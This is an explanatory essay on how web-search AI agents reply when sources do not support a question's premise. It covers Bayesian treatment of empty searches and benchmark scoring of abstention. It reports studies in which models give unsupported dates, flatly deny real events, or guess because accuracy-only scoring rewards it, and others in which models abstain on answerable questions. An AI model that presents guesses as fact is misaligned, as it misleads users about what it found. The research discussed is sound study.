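# How web-search AI agents handle questions whose premise their sources do not support

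## Search agents, unsupported premises and the possible replies

A search agent is a language model that searches the web before it answers. It writes queries and reads the results, often over several rounds. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way when web search is on.

Many questions put to a search agent take something for granted, which is called the question's premise. For example, someone who asks when a minister resigned assumes that she did. If the agent finds no support for the premise, it may correct the user, say that it found nothing, infer a likely date from other clues, or give a date that appears in none of its sources. Which of these it should do depends largely on why the search found no support, and the results rarely show this. An unsupported premise, one for which the retrieved sources give no evidence, may still be true. Most problems come from treating an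 unsupported premise as false or from not noticing that support is missing.

### How a search agent works

A user might ask, "On what date did the minister resign?", after the conversation has established which minister is meant. The model receives this question along with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and often the current date. The date matters a good deal for recent events. The agent prompt in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) requires the model to use the current time as its reference point, convert words like "yesterday" into calendar dates before it searches, and check the publication date of each page it visits.

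The model then decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. A question about a resignation should therefore prompt a search, though developers can use the system prompt to make Claude search more or less readily.

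The agent then sends a query, perhaps "transport minister resignation date", to a search engine, which returns a ranked list. Each result in Anthropic's tool has an address, a title, the content and the time the site was last updated. The update time is easy to misread, since a site that changed yesterday may still carry a two-year-old sentence about who runs the ministry. A reasoning model using OpenAI's tool can also open a page from the list and search it for a phrase.

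After reading, the model either writes another query or stops searching. Microsoft contrasts this with a simpler mode, in which the model passes the user's question directly to the search tool and relies on the top-ranked sources, without multi-step planning. In that mode, the model doesn't reword a badly worded question and try again. Anthropic says an agent that manages its own search usually runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparisons. Developers can cap the number of searches, and failed searches count toward the cap. OpenAI by default limits how much text a run of searches may return. When the model stops searching, it writes its answer and cites the pages it used.

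Claude can easily recognise when the search tool breaks down because it receives an error code. A search that runs properly but matches nothing returns an empty list and no error. A search can also return a full list of useless results, such as ten pages on the minister's career that never mention her leaving. These last two outcomes are equivalent for the question at hand, so "empty search" can refer to both.

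### The training cutoff

A language model learns from text that ends at a certain date, called its training cutoff. Anthropic's table of models lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give 9 November as its launch date. So at launch the model had learned nothing in training about the previous four months, including any resignations. When it is used closed-book, meaning without search, it can only guess the date of an event from that period.

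Training leaves a model with an old picture of the world, in which the minister is still in office. A model that trusts this picture over the user's question will deny that she resigned. Anthropic has had to guard against this in the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Anthropic describes a suspension connected with export controls that came after the model's cutoff, and instructs Claude to confirm it if asked, not deny it. A company can do that for a handful of events that it expects users to raise, but it needs a general rule for everything else. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains such a rule, under which Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it cannot verify without search.

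### Premises, and the first work on checking them

Linguists call a premise of this sort a presupposition. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) defines presuppositions as implicit assumptions that the parties to a conversation take for granted. A speaker who says "I love my hedgehog" presupposes that she has one, and she still does if she says "I don't love my hedgehog", because negating the sentence does not remove the assumption.

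Some words carry presuppositions, and question words are among the most common. "When did the minister resign?" presupposes that she resigned. "Why did she resign?" also presupposes that there was a reason. "Who took over when she resigned?" presupposes a successor, and its "when" clause presupposes the resignation. The article "the" presupposes one particular minister, and verbs such as "find out" presuppose the truth of what follows them, as in "When did the press find out that she had resigned?" "Did the minister resign?" does not presuppose the resignation, so it is a much safer question to put to a search agent.

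Answering a "when" question with a date implies that the event happened. In January 2021, Kim and colleagues found that Google answered the question in their paper's title, "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", with Thomas Edison. Bing gave 1896 as the year Marie Curie discovered uranium, though she did not discover it. They also examined 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries paired with Wikipedia pages. For 30 of them, both annotators attributed the problem to a premise that the page did not support. Another 6 were unanswerable because of a retrieval error. For example, one user asked when the Salvation Army came to Australia, and the system retrieved a page about the Safe Schools Coalition.

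Kim and colleagues' remedy was a system that turned a question into the statements it presupposes, checked each against the source, and built an explanation from any that failed. Asked when *Back to the Future Part 4* comes out, it would reply that it could not verify that the film comes out at any time. The researchers chose "could not verify" over "false" because the system checked only one document, and another might support the premise. Five raters preferred hand-polished replies of this kind to a bare statement that the question was unanswerable. But the best model judged 79% of the presuppositions correctly, barely better than the 78% it would have scored by always giving the more common verdict.

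In *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) put about thirty questions a week from the news quizzes of CNN, The Week and USA Today to several systems, including OpenAI's GPT-3, with and without articles from a Google search. Over a year, search raised the share of free-text answers that exactly matched the answer key from 15.3% to 34.6%. But when the articles did not contain the answer, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated one. A question of 8 July 2022 asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The answer key gave Boris Johnson, who as prime minister was head of government, not head of state, so the question itself contained a small false premise. Without search, GPT-3 named Shinzo Abe. The Google search returned five articles about other resignations, the newest ten months old, and GPT-3 then named Andrew Cuomo, who had resigned as governor of New York the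 year before.

Kasai and colleagues wanted a system that would detect such gaps and then either widen the search or tell the user. Current agents widen the search by themselves, but it is less certain that they tell the user.

### Four cases behind one empty search

Suppose that the agent has looked for the minister's resignation and found nothing. At least four states of the world could lie behind that.

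- **She never resigned.** There is no event to report, and newspapers do not announce each morning that a minister is still in her job. Kim and colleagues make the general point that texts rarely state negative facts outright.
- **She resigned an hour ago.** The first reports may not have reached the search index. OpenAI's tool also has a setting that restricts it to cached pages, and with that setting on, even a published report could stay out of reach.
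- **Only a local paper reported it.** The page exists, but it ranks low, or it is in a language in which the agent did not search.
- **She has announced her resignation, but it is not yet in effect.** The reports have her "stepping down at the end of the month", and a query for the date on which she "resigned" can pass them by.

Only the first of these makes the question unanswerable in the strict sense that no direct answer to it would be correct. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) sort unanswerable questions into three kinds: those with a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), those whose answer is unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), and those that lack context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). These kinds can overlap. Asked in 2026, the World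 Cup question also has the false premise that somebody has already won, and in 2030 it will become answerable. Questions about dated events often change kind in this way. The minister's question would lack context too if the conversation had not settled who she was.

The local paper's report is a case of retrieval failure, because the information exists and the search missed it. The resignation of an hour ago is too, if somebody has published it. If nobody has, no search could find it, but the question still has a correct answer. The announced resignation is less clear-cut, because its premise is half true and the question assumes one date when there are two, the day of the announcement and the day she leaves.

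*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions with deliberate flaws, marks the point at which an agent had enough evidence to decline. A page that contradicts the premise counts, and so does one that shows the answer to be unknown, but sparse results and repeated failed searches do not. This rule seems right as a safeguard against hasty conclusions, but it is too strict as a general principle, since an empty search can lower the probability that the supposed event happened, and by a lot if reports would have been easy to find.

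### The possible replies

Faced with the empty search, or with one that turned up a little more, the agent can do any of the following.

| Reply | Sample sentence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Premise correction | "She has not resigned; she took questions in parliament as minister this morning." | A source that contradicts the premise |
| Abstention | "I found no report that she has resigned, so I can't give a date." | The empty search, described as such |
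| Hedged answer | "Possibly 2 December: one local paper gives that date, but I found no confirmation." | Some evidence, with its weakness stated |
| Inferred answer | "Her deputy has signed the ministry's orders since 3 December, so she probably left around then." | Indirect signs or background knowledge |
| Unsupported answer | "She resigned on 2 December." | Nothing in the retrieved sources |
| Flat denial | "The minister did not resign." | The empty search alone, or an old picture from training |
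| Searching until the budget runs out | "Search limit reached", or no reply at all | No decision |

A premise correction and a flat denial can use the same words but differ in what the agent has read. A user who sees only the sentence cannot tell them apart unless the agent cites something. Inferred and unsupported answers are also similar. Without the deputy's signature, the inferred answer would be a date with no stated basis.

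Xie, Gopinath and colleagues count as abstention any reply that deliberately withholds a direct answer, including one that offers partial information or asks for clarification, as well as "I don't know". Evaluations differ in how they classify hedged answers. Xie, Sun and colleagues also look at the reason an agent gives for declining. If a user asks when a minister resigned and she never did, the reply "The exact date of her resignation is not public" withholds the date but leaves the user believing that she resigned.

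The outcome in the last row happens in practice. One test question asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 Olympics, which nobody has chosen yet. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-27B, two Chinese open-weight models, each used all eight permitted searches and returned no answer. A model can also draw the wrong inference from what it finds. Another question assumed that Bo Jackson, a long-retired athlete, still plays for a team. Kimi-K2.5, also Chinese, caught the error without search. With search, it found that Jackson is an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, took this to mean he was on the team, and answered the question.

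### Which reply fits which case

If she never resigned, premise correction is the best reply, but the agent needs dated evidence that she is still in office, such as a report of her in parliament this morning. Without such evidence, it should abstain. A flat denial would then be true only by luck, because the same method could produce the same denial an hour after a real resignation, when it would be false.

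In the case of the minister who resigned an hour ago, the evidence supports only abstention. It helps if the agent says when it searched and adds that very recent news may not have appeared yet. This morning's session in parliament would be misleading evidence, because it took place before she resigned. A careful premise correction therefore also states a time, as in "As of this morning she was still minister."

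In the case of the local paper's report, the agent should first search better, perhaps with the name of her constituency or in the local language. If it finds the report, it can give the date, name the paper, and hedge according to how reliable a single local report is. If it doesn't, it should again abstain. An inferred answer is defensible when the evidence is real and the agent states it, as with the deputy's signature, though a deputy would also sign for a minister on sick leave. A hedged answer with no evidence behind it ("She seems to have left in early December, but I couldn't confirm this") is still a guess, and is worse than abstaining.

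If she has announced her departure but not yet left, the most useful reply corrects the false part of the premise and answers the rest: "She announced on 1 December that she will resign, but she stays in office until the 31st." For questions that wrongly assume a single answer, Kim and colleagues similarly proposed giving all the possible answers instead of only pointing out the mistake. If the agent has not found the announcement, its best reply is again to abstain.

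The unsupported answer fits none of the four, even when the date happens to be right, because the user cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one. Using up the search budget without replying doesn't fit any of them either. An agent whose searches keep failing can always stop one search early and report what it looked for.

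## When finding nothing is evidence that nothing happened

An agent that searches for the minister's resignation and finds no report should still judge how likely it is that she resigned, based on how probable the resignation was before the search and how good the search was at finding such reports. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

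### The probability after an empty search

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the event happened. Let d be the chance that the search finds a report if the event happened, and f the chance that it finds a misleading report, such as a false rumour or an article about a namesake, if the event did not happen.

A search can come back empty because the event happened and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). It can also come back empty because nothing happened and nothing misled the agent, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability that the event happened, given the empty search, is the share of missed events in the total:

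p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here are three illustrative cases with f set to zero.

| Case | p | d | Probability after the empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous event, such as a president's death last week | 0.5 | 0.99 | about 1% |
| An obscure court filing | 0.5 | 0.2 | about 44% |
| A credible user asks about something an hour old | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 82% |

If a search finds nothing about the president, the supposed event almost certainly didn't happen. Finding nothing about the filing lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%, so the agent learns little from searching. The hour-old event probably happened even if the search finds nothing, and an agent that denied it in such cases would be wrong about four times in five.

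The rule is simpler in odds. An empty search multiplies the odds that the event happened by (1 − d)/(1 − f), so odds of 9 to 1 for the hour-old event become 4.5 to 1. If d equals f, the multiplier is 1 and the search doesn't change the odds. Raising f makes an empty search weaker evidence, because when false reports are common, an empty search is somewhat less likely even if nothing happened. With f at 0.1, the probability for the filing is 47% instead of 44%.

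The formula also shows how good a search must be before an agent can safely deny that an event happened. Suppose the agent may deny it only if the chance of being wrong is at most 5%. If the event was 50% likely before the search, d must be at least about 95%. If it was 90% likely, d must be at least about 99.4%, which few searches for recent news could reach.

### Why searches miss things

People often conclude that something didn't happen because they would have heard about it if it had. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg set out conditions under which this reasoning works, and *Knowing from not knowing* develops them further. Roughly, someone must reliably cover events of that kind, enough time must have passed for a report to appear, and the report must be able to reach the person drawing the conclusion. For a search agent, d is low when any of these conditions fails.

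News coverage misses events that no journalist thinks worth a story, like most court filings. It can also miss very large developments that happen slowly. A writer in the Illinois Times describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the decline had attracted little news coverage.

Timing matters most for recent events, because an index that holds no report after an hour may hold hundreds by the next day. If a search the next day would find a report of a real event 99% of the time but finds none, the 82% in the table drops to about 8%. An agent can learn a lot by searching again later, though few users will wait.

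An agent may miss even a published report, because of the mismatches of language and wording already mentioned or because a paywall hides everything but a vague headline. More searches help. Five independent searches that each had a 20% chance of finding the filing would together find it 67% of the time. But five rewordings of one query to one search engine are far from independent, and all five will fail if the filing isn't in the index.

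Pages that repeat each other also make agents less likely to reach the primary evidence. In *EchoSpec* (2026), copies of a claim filled the top search results and led agents to stop early. Three agents reached the primary evidence in 53–72% of runs when one copy was in circulation, but in only 20–31% when there were eight.

An agent may also fail to notice that its search has failed, since a search engine usually returns its best matches however poor they are. For *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) deleted from a search index the Wikipedia articles that answered 557 questions. With an ordinary search tool, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on an average of 24% of these questions. They abstained on 84% when the tool instead returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. With the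 same message, abstention by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1% to 3%, because they answered from memory. Opus 5.5 was right about as often as it gave a wrong or hedged answer. Memory gives a model some basis for answering a question about an old fact in Wikipedia, but not one about a resignation after its training cutoff.

Agents can also read too much into a failed search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the correct answer from the search results, and every model then scored lower than it had without search. With those documents gone, searching could not turn up support for the correct answer, so finding none was no reason to give up a plausible answer. The agents could not know this, but they gave up answers they had right after seeing useless results.

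### The question as testimony

The other input, p, is higher than the rate at which ministers resign, because the question itself is weak evidence that this minister did. People seldom ask when a minister resigned unless they have read or heard that she did.

The premise of a user's question is weak evidence, partly because all testimony is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a "Vulnerability problem", in which the hearer often has only the speaker's word to go on. A question is even weaker evidence than a statement, because the user has not vouched for the premise and may never have thought about it.

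Even so, the effect on p can be large. Suppose the chance of this minister resigning in a given week is 1%, and a user is 50 times as likely to ask for the date if she has resigned as if she hasn't. The question then raises the odds that she has resigned from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. The factor of 50 is a guess, and it should vary with the user. It should be higher for someone who writes "I just heard on the radio that she's gone" than for someone who seems to have confused her with another minister. A viral hoax will prompt thousands of people to ask the same question, but their agreement is weak evidence because they all got the story from one source.

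The right p also depends on where the question comes from. In a test set with only false premises, p is zero and the agent is always right to doubt the premise. An agent tuned on such a set could become too ready to deny what ordinary users tell it, since most people who ask when something happened are presumably asking about a real event.

### Arguments from ignorance

"This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" relies on negative evidence, but it can be a good argument if the tests were good, as *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) points out. Logic textbooks have long treated reasoning from silence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, which goes back to John Locke. The paper's example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." An earlier paper, *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*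 (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004), concluded that the textbook examples are weak but not unsound.

The philosopher Douglas Walton stated the acceptable version as a deduction: I have no evidence for the claim; if it were true, I would have evidence; therefore it is false. This is valid, but its second premise is almost never certain. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) replaces the certainty with probabilities. On this account, failing to find evidence counts against a claim whenever that evidence was more likely to turn up if the claim was true than if it was false (d > f in the notation above). The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong in such cases, although the evidence may be very slight.

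Stephens illustrates this with a cabin in the snow. The absence of bear tracks outside is some evidence that no bear has visited, but it is no evidence at all if nobody has looked or if a friend staying at the cabin always covers the tracks. A government that censors the news can hide evidence from a search agent in the same way, so a lack of reports in a tightly controlled press is little evidence of whether a minister has fallen from favour.

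The philosophers Eva and Hartmann object that standard Bayesian theory has no canonical way to update on the mere absence of evidence. Stephens's requirement that somebody has searched partly answers this, because a failed search is itself an observation. The objection is stronger against a closed-book model that denies an event because it has no memory of it. Such a model has not searched, and it would have no memory of an event after its training cutoff whether or not the event happened.

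Ordinary people seem to weigh missing evidence in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate arguments from 0 to 10. Negative arguments scored only slightly below positive ones (4.27 against 4.53), while source reliability made a much larger difference (5.58 against 3.21). In a second experiment, 72 students judged inferences from what a train timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes or a newspaper archive did or did not mention, and the strength of the inference varied with the source.

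Hahn and colleagues explain this by how complete each source is, which can be a matter of degree. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't declined the invitation. If nobody has replied yet, this is no evidence that he's coming. Confidence that he is should rise with the number of replies, and if everyone has replied, he is coming.

### Complete lists and the open web

In the extreme case, a system treats every statement that it cannot prove from its records as false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) calls this the closed-world assumption and contrasts it with the open-world assumption, which leaves such statements undecided. The closed-world assumption suits an airline's database, which lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the airline doesn't fly that route.

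The web as a whole is incomplete, because nobody undertakes to publish everything that happens and no search engine indexes everything that people publish. But some parts of the web are complete, and an agent can use the closed-world assumption there. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Efficient Sensor Management for Planning*, applied the same idea in an early software agent for the Unix operating system and called it local closed-world information. Once the agent has listed a directory, it can conclude that any file not on the list is absent from that directory, but it can conclude nothing about the rest of the disk. Similarly, the agent in *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), which works in a simulated environment, may deny that an object is in a container only after it has opened the container and received a complete list of the contents.

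For the minister, the equivalent would be an official record of every ministerial departure. If that record is complete up to yesterday and doesn't mention her, the agent can say that she had not left office by then, but not whether she left this morning. Checking such a record may be more informative than running ten more news searches. Systems that settle forecasting questions face the same issue when a deadline passes without a report.

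*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which presents a method for specifying how business agents should behave, gives a procedure for deciding when finding nothing is evidence that nothing happened. The system labels each piece of required evidence as found, looked up without a match, stale, or missing because the lookup failed. A failed lookup never counts as a "no", and a lookup without a match counts as one only if the designers have decided that the source's coverage is good enough.

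### Can models recognise a complete source?

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether language models can tell when a lack of evidence justifies answering "no". They gave each model a question and evidence that did not mention the thing in question. The model had to choose between "certified negative", meaning a justified "no", and "unknown". "Certified negative" was correct only if the evidence was complete for the exact scope of the question. The models did no searching, so the test measures only how they judge evidence after it has been found.

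The main dataset has 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples about academic records, grant eligibility, drug contraindications, legal rules, and proceedings and catalogues. The examples in each pair have the same question and list the same facts, but describe the source differently. One pair asks whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and lists three titles that don't contain the phrase. The answer is a certified negative if the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and unknown if they come from the "highlights digest". In half the pairs, the inadequate source is incomplete, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but for the wrong scope, such as an index of the main track when the question is about all tracks.

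Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, with seven prompts. In the simplest prompt, they asked only for a label. In others, they stated the rule, asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to choose "unknown" when unsure, or had it review its first answer. In the "certificate" prompts, they had the model write down the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence, then judge whether the evidence was complete for the question.

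The first figure in each cell of the table is the over-closure rate, the percentage of "unknown" cases in which the model wrongly certified a negative. The second is the under-closure rate, the percentage of justified negatives that the model wrongly called unknown.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| Rule stated | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
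| Rule, with reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, "unknown" if unsure | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rule, with review | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |
| Certificate | 20 / 14 | 13 / 11 | 56 / 2 |
| Certificate, with reasoning | 25 / 4 | 18 / 7 | 40 / 2 |

With the simplest prompt, all three models answered "no" too often. Gemma answered "no" in three-quarters of the cases where the correct answer was "unknown". Stating the rule and asking for reasoning improved every model's results overall, and raised the share of pairs that Haiku got entirely right from 48% to 80%. Most of the other changes reduced one type of error but increased the other. When Qwen reviewed its answers, it gave far fewer incorrect "no" answers than with the rule alone, but it failed to answer "no" in 42% of the cases where "no" was justified.

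The models did worst when the only clue to whether a list was complete was the kind of source, such as "master index" or "highlights digest". With the simplest prompt, they recognised 87–100% of the complete sources but only 0–25% of the partial ones. With the rule and reasoning added, they still recognised only 7–22% of the partial sources, although the same prompt had nearly eliminated errors where the text stated whether the list was complete. When the models filled in a certificate wrongly, they most often went wrong first in describing what the evidence covered.

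A further 533 sets of examples used real documents, either the proceedings of language-technology conferences or American drug labels. For the labels, a typical question was whether the full warnings section contains a certain phrase. With the rule and reasoning, the models correctly gave a negative answer in 89–100% of the cases where the complete proceedings justified one. When they saw only some of the titles, Qwen answered "unknown" in 67% of cases, Haiku in 28% and Gemma in 3%.

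These results are worrying for search agents, since a page of search results seldom shows how much it leaves out. Larger models may well do better. The two labels are stricter than Bayes' rule. If a search has a 99% chance of finding a president's death and finds nothing, Min and colleagues' rule would still require "unknown" because the search is not complete, although "almost certainly not" would be a better answer.

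Models can also be too cautious, even when the prompt specifies which records are complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave six models facts and rules about matters such as whether a software service may be deployed. When a missing fact belonged to a category that the prompt declared complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly called it false only 62% of the time, and Mistral Medium 3.5 only 57%. Both correctly answered "unknown" every time the category was open, meaning possibly incomplete. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes of either kind, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

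In another test, Belardinelli and colleagues split the evidence between a complete source and a partial one. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in the partial source as proof of absence in 30% of the relevant cases, while V4 Pro never did. Search agents often encounter both kinds of source on one page of results, such as an official register alongside ten news stories. A minister's absence from the register is much stronger evidence than her absence from the stories.

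## How evaluations score answers, hedges and abstentions

An agent that thinks a minister probably resigned on 3 December has to decide whether to give that date. How sure it should be before answering depends on how much worse a wrong date is than no date. In a test, the scoring rule sets that difference. Developers compare models by their test scores and try to raise them, so the rule can also affect how agents reply to ordinary users.

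### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. An agent whose answer has probability c of being right can expect to score

c − k(1 − c)

If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the agent's probability of being right, c, is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 0% with no penalty (k = 0), so any guess is worth making. It rises to 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. An agent that is 60% sure the answer is 3 December would score an average of 0.6 by answering with no penalty, 0.2 with a penalty of 1 and −0.6 with a penalty of 3.

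The 60% has to be the probability that both the premise and the date are right. In the earlier example of an event an hour old, the probability that it had happened was still 82% after an empty search. If the agent is 70% sure of the time given that the event happened, its answer has a 57% chance of being right. It should then answer if the penalty is 1 and abstain if the penalty is 3.

A flat denial is also a guess. The obscure court filing had a 44% chance of existing after an empty search, so "There was no such filing" had a 56% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the denial scores better on average than abstaining. A mild penalty can therefore encourage unfounded denials as well as invented dates.

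### Does accuracy-only scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep confidently stating falsehoods partly because tests don't penalize wrong answers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". However unsure the model is, its best guess may be right, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric may put "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains made-up facts.

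An agent that searches well has fewer occasions to guess, but search does not remove the incentive to guess. When the agent's search finds nothing, a test with no penalty for wrong answers still favours a guess over an honest report that it found nothing.

Kalai and colleagues don't think that more specialist tests of hallucination would help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They propose changing the existing benchmarks instead. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, and the penalty would be t/(1 − t), which is the threshold formula solved for k. A target of 75% needs a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. The United Nations University's *why ai keeps making up facts* restates the rule with the correct 3.)

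Stating the target in the question is the newer part of the proposal. If the question doesn't state the penalty, the choice of penalty largely decides the ranking, because a low penalty favors models that answer readily and a high one favors cautious models. If the question does state it, a single model could do best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. Some school exams already work like this, and the American SAT once did.

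The argument shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not that benchmarks caused models to learn to guess. Models released under the same leaderboards have differed widely in how often they abstain. On one 2024 test, described below, GPT-4o left 1% of questions unanswered and Claude 3 Sonnet left 75%. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain even when most leaderboards give it no credit for that.

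A confidence target also helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will answer under a 75% target and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Kalai and colleagues themselves call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a false trichotomy. It counts all errors as equally bad, whether a date is off by a day or by ten years, and it has no category for hedged answers or clarifying questions.

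### Tests with three or four grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the OpenAI test on which GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet differed so much. The test has 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer, and about a third of the answers are dates. A judge model (a language model that grades other models' replies) marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.

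The judge grades a reply on its claims and ignores hedging. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, however unsure it sounds. A reply that gives the full right answer and then says that it would need checking is correct.

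Other researchers have since reworded the judge's instructions. The version in *Cortex* (2026) extends "not attempted" to uncertain replies and replies too vague to make a factual claim. A hedged right answer may therefore be graded as "correct" in one paper's SimpleQA results and "not attempted" in another's.

The three grades must still be combined into one score. The table below scores SimpleQA results from 2024 under three different penalties for wrong answers, in points per 100 questions. The models could not search the web and were not told that wrong answers would lose points.

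| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.2 | −22.6 | −144.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 28.9 | −7.2 | −79.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 5.1 | −14.5 | −53.7 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest-scoring of the three models is different under each penalty. Claude 3 Haiku scores highest when the penalty is 3, even though it gave by far the fewest correct answers. A program that always abstained would outscore all three models under either penalty.

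Wei and colleagues' main summary figure was an F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. They warned that it can reward guessing by a model that is at least 50% sure, but it can also reward less confident guesses. With N questions, a attempts and r right answers, the F-score is 2r/(N + a), and one more guess raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggested a fixed penalty as an alternative that avoids this problem.

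*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, used a fixed penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The test gave models without search 6,000 specialist questions and told them to answer only if confident. The score, from −100 to 100, was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Only three of 36 models scored above zero when the test came out, so a model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth.

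Models have since improved. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Always abstaining still scores 0, so it no longer ranks near the top.

AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. If the right figure is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and scores 0, the same as "I don't know". An agent that says "early December" because it is unsure of the day would presumably also score 0, although the user would learn something.

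The company also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly, about as many as any model, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest instead of abstaining.

Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models uses accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience separately instead of the net score. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, a weight of 5%. A model that always abstained would therefore get a third of the credit available from these two measures. How likely a guess must be to be correct before it raises the score varies with the model. A model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 30% gains from guessing only if the guess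 is more than about 59% likely to be correct.

### Grading replies to questions with no direct answer

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain only questions with a right answer. A question with a false premise needs another rule, and benchmarks have used several.

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced an early scoring rule for false premises with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, some of which have false premises. On those questions, a reply earned credit only if it pointed out the false premise. This rule suits an agent that has found evidence against the premise, but it gives no credit to an agent that has found no evidence either way and abstains, even though abstaining is then the justified reply.

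Another approach, used in the MultiHoax dataset, is to offer "I do not know" as a multiple-choice option. This removes the need for a judge model, but it shows the model being tested that it may abstain, and users seldom say so. The format also gives the model no way to explain what is wrong with the question. If every question in the set had a false premise, a model that always chose this option would get full marks.

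OverSearchQA, a benchmark for search agents by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, lets models reply freely. For answerable questions, its judge uses SimpleQA's three grades. For unanswerable ones, the judge decides only whether the reply is an abstention. A reply that points out the false premise and then answers a corrected version of the question counts as an abstention.

Two of the judge's instructions conflict on hedged answers, so the judge has to choose between them. Under the first, a reply that answers the question as written without sufficient caveats is not an abstention, which implies that one with sufficient caveats can be. Under a later instruction, on search, an agent that expresses caveats but still answers has not abstained.

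Replies that give several answers are also hard to classify. For questions that lack context, the instructions accept a balanced reply that covers more than one perspective. Yet Xie, Gopinath and colleagues describe a similar reply as a failure. When asked how many years "we" have been at war, GPT-4o-mini searched and then listed four current conflicts. The researchers had wanted it to ask which war the user meant.

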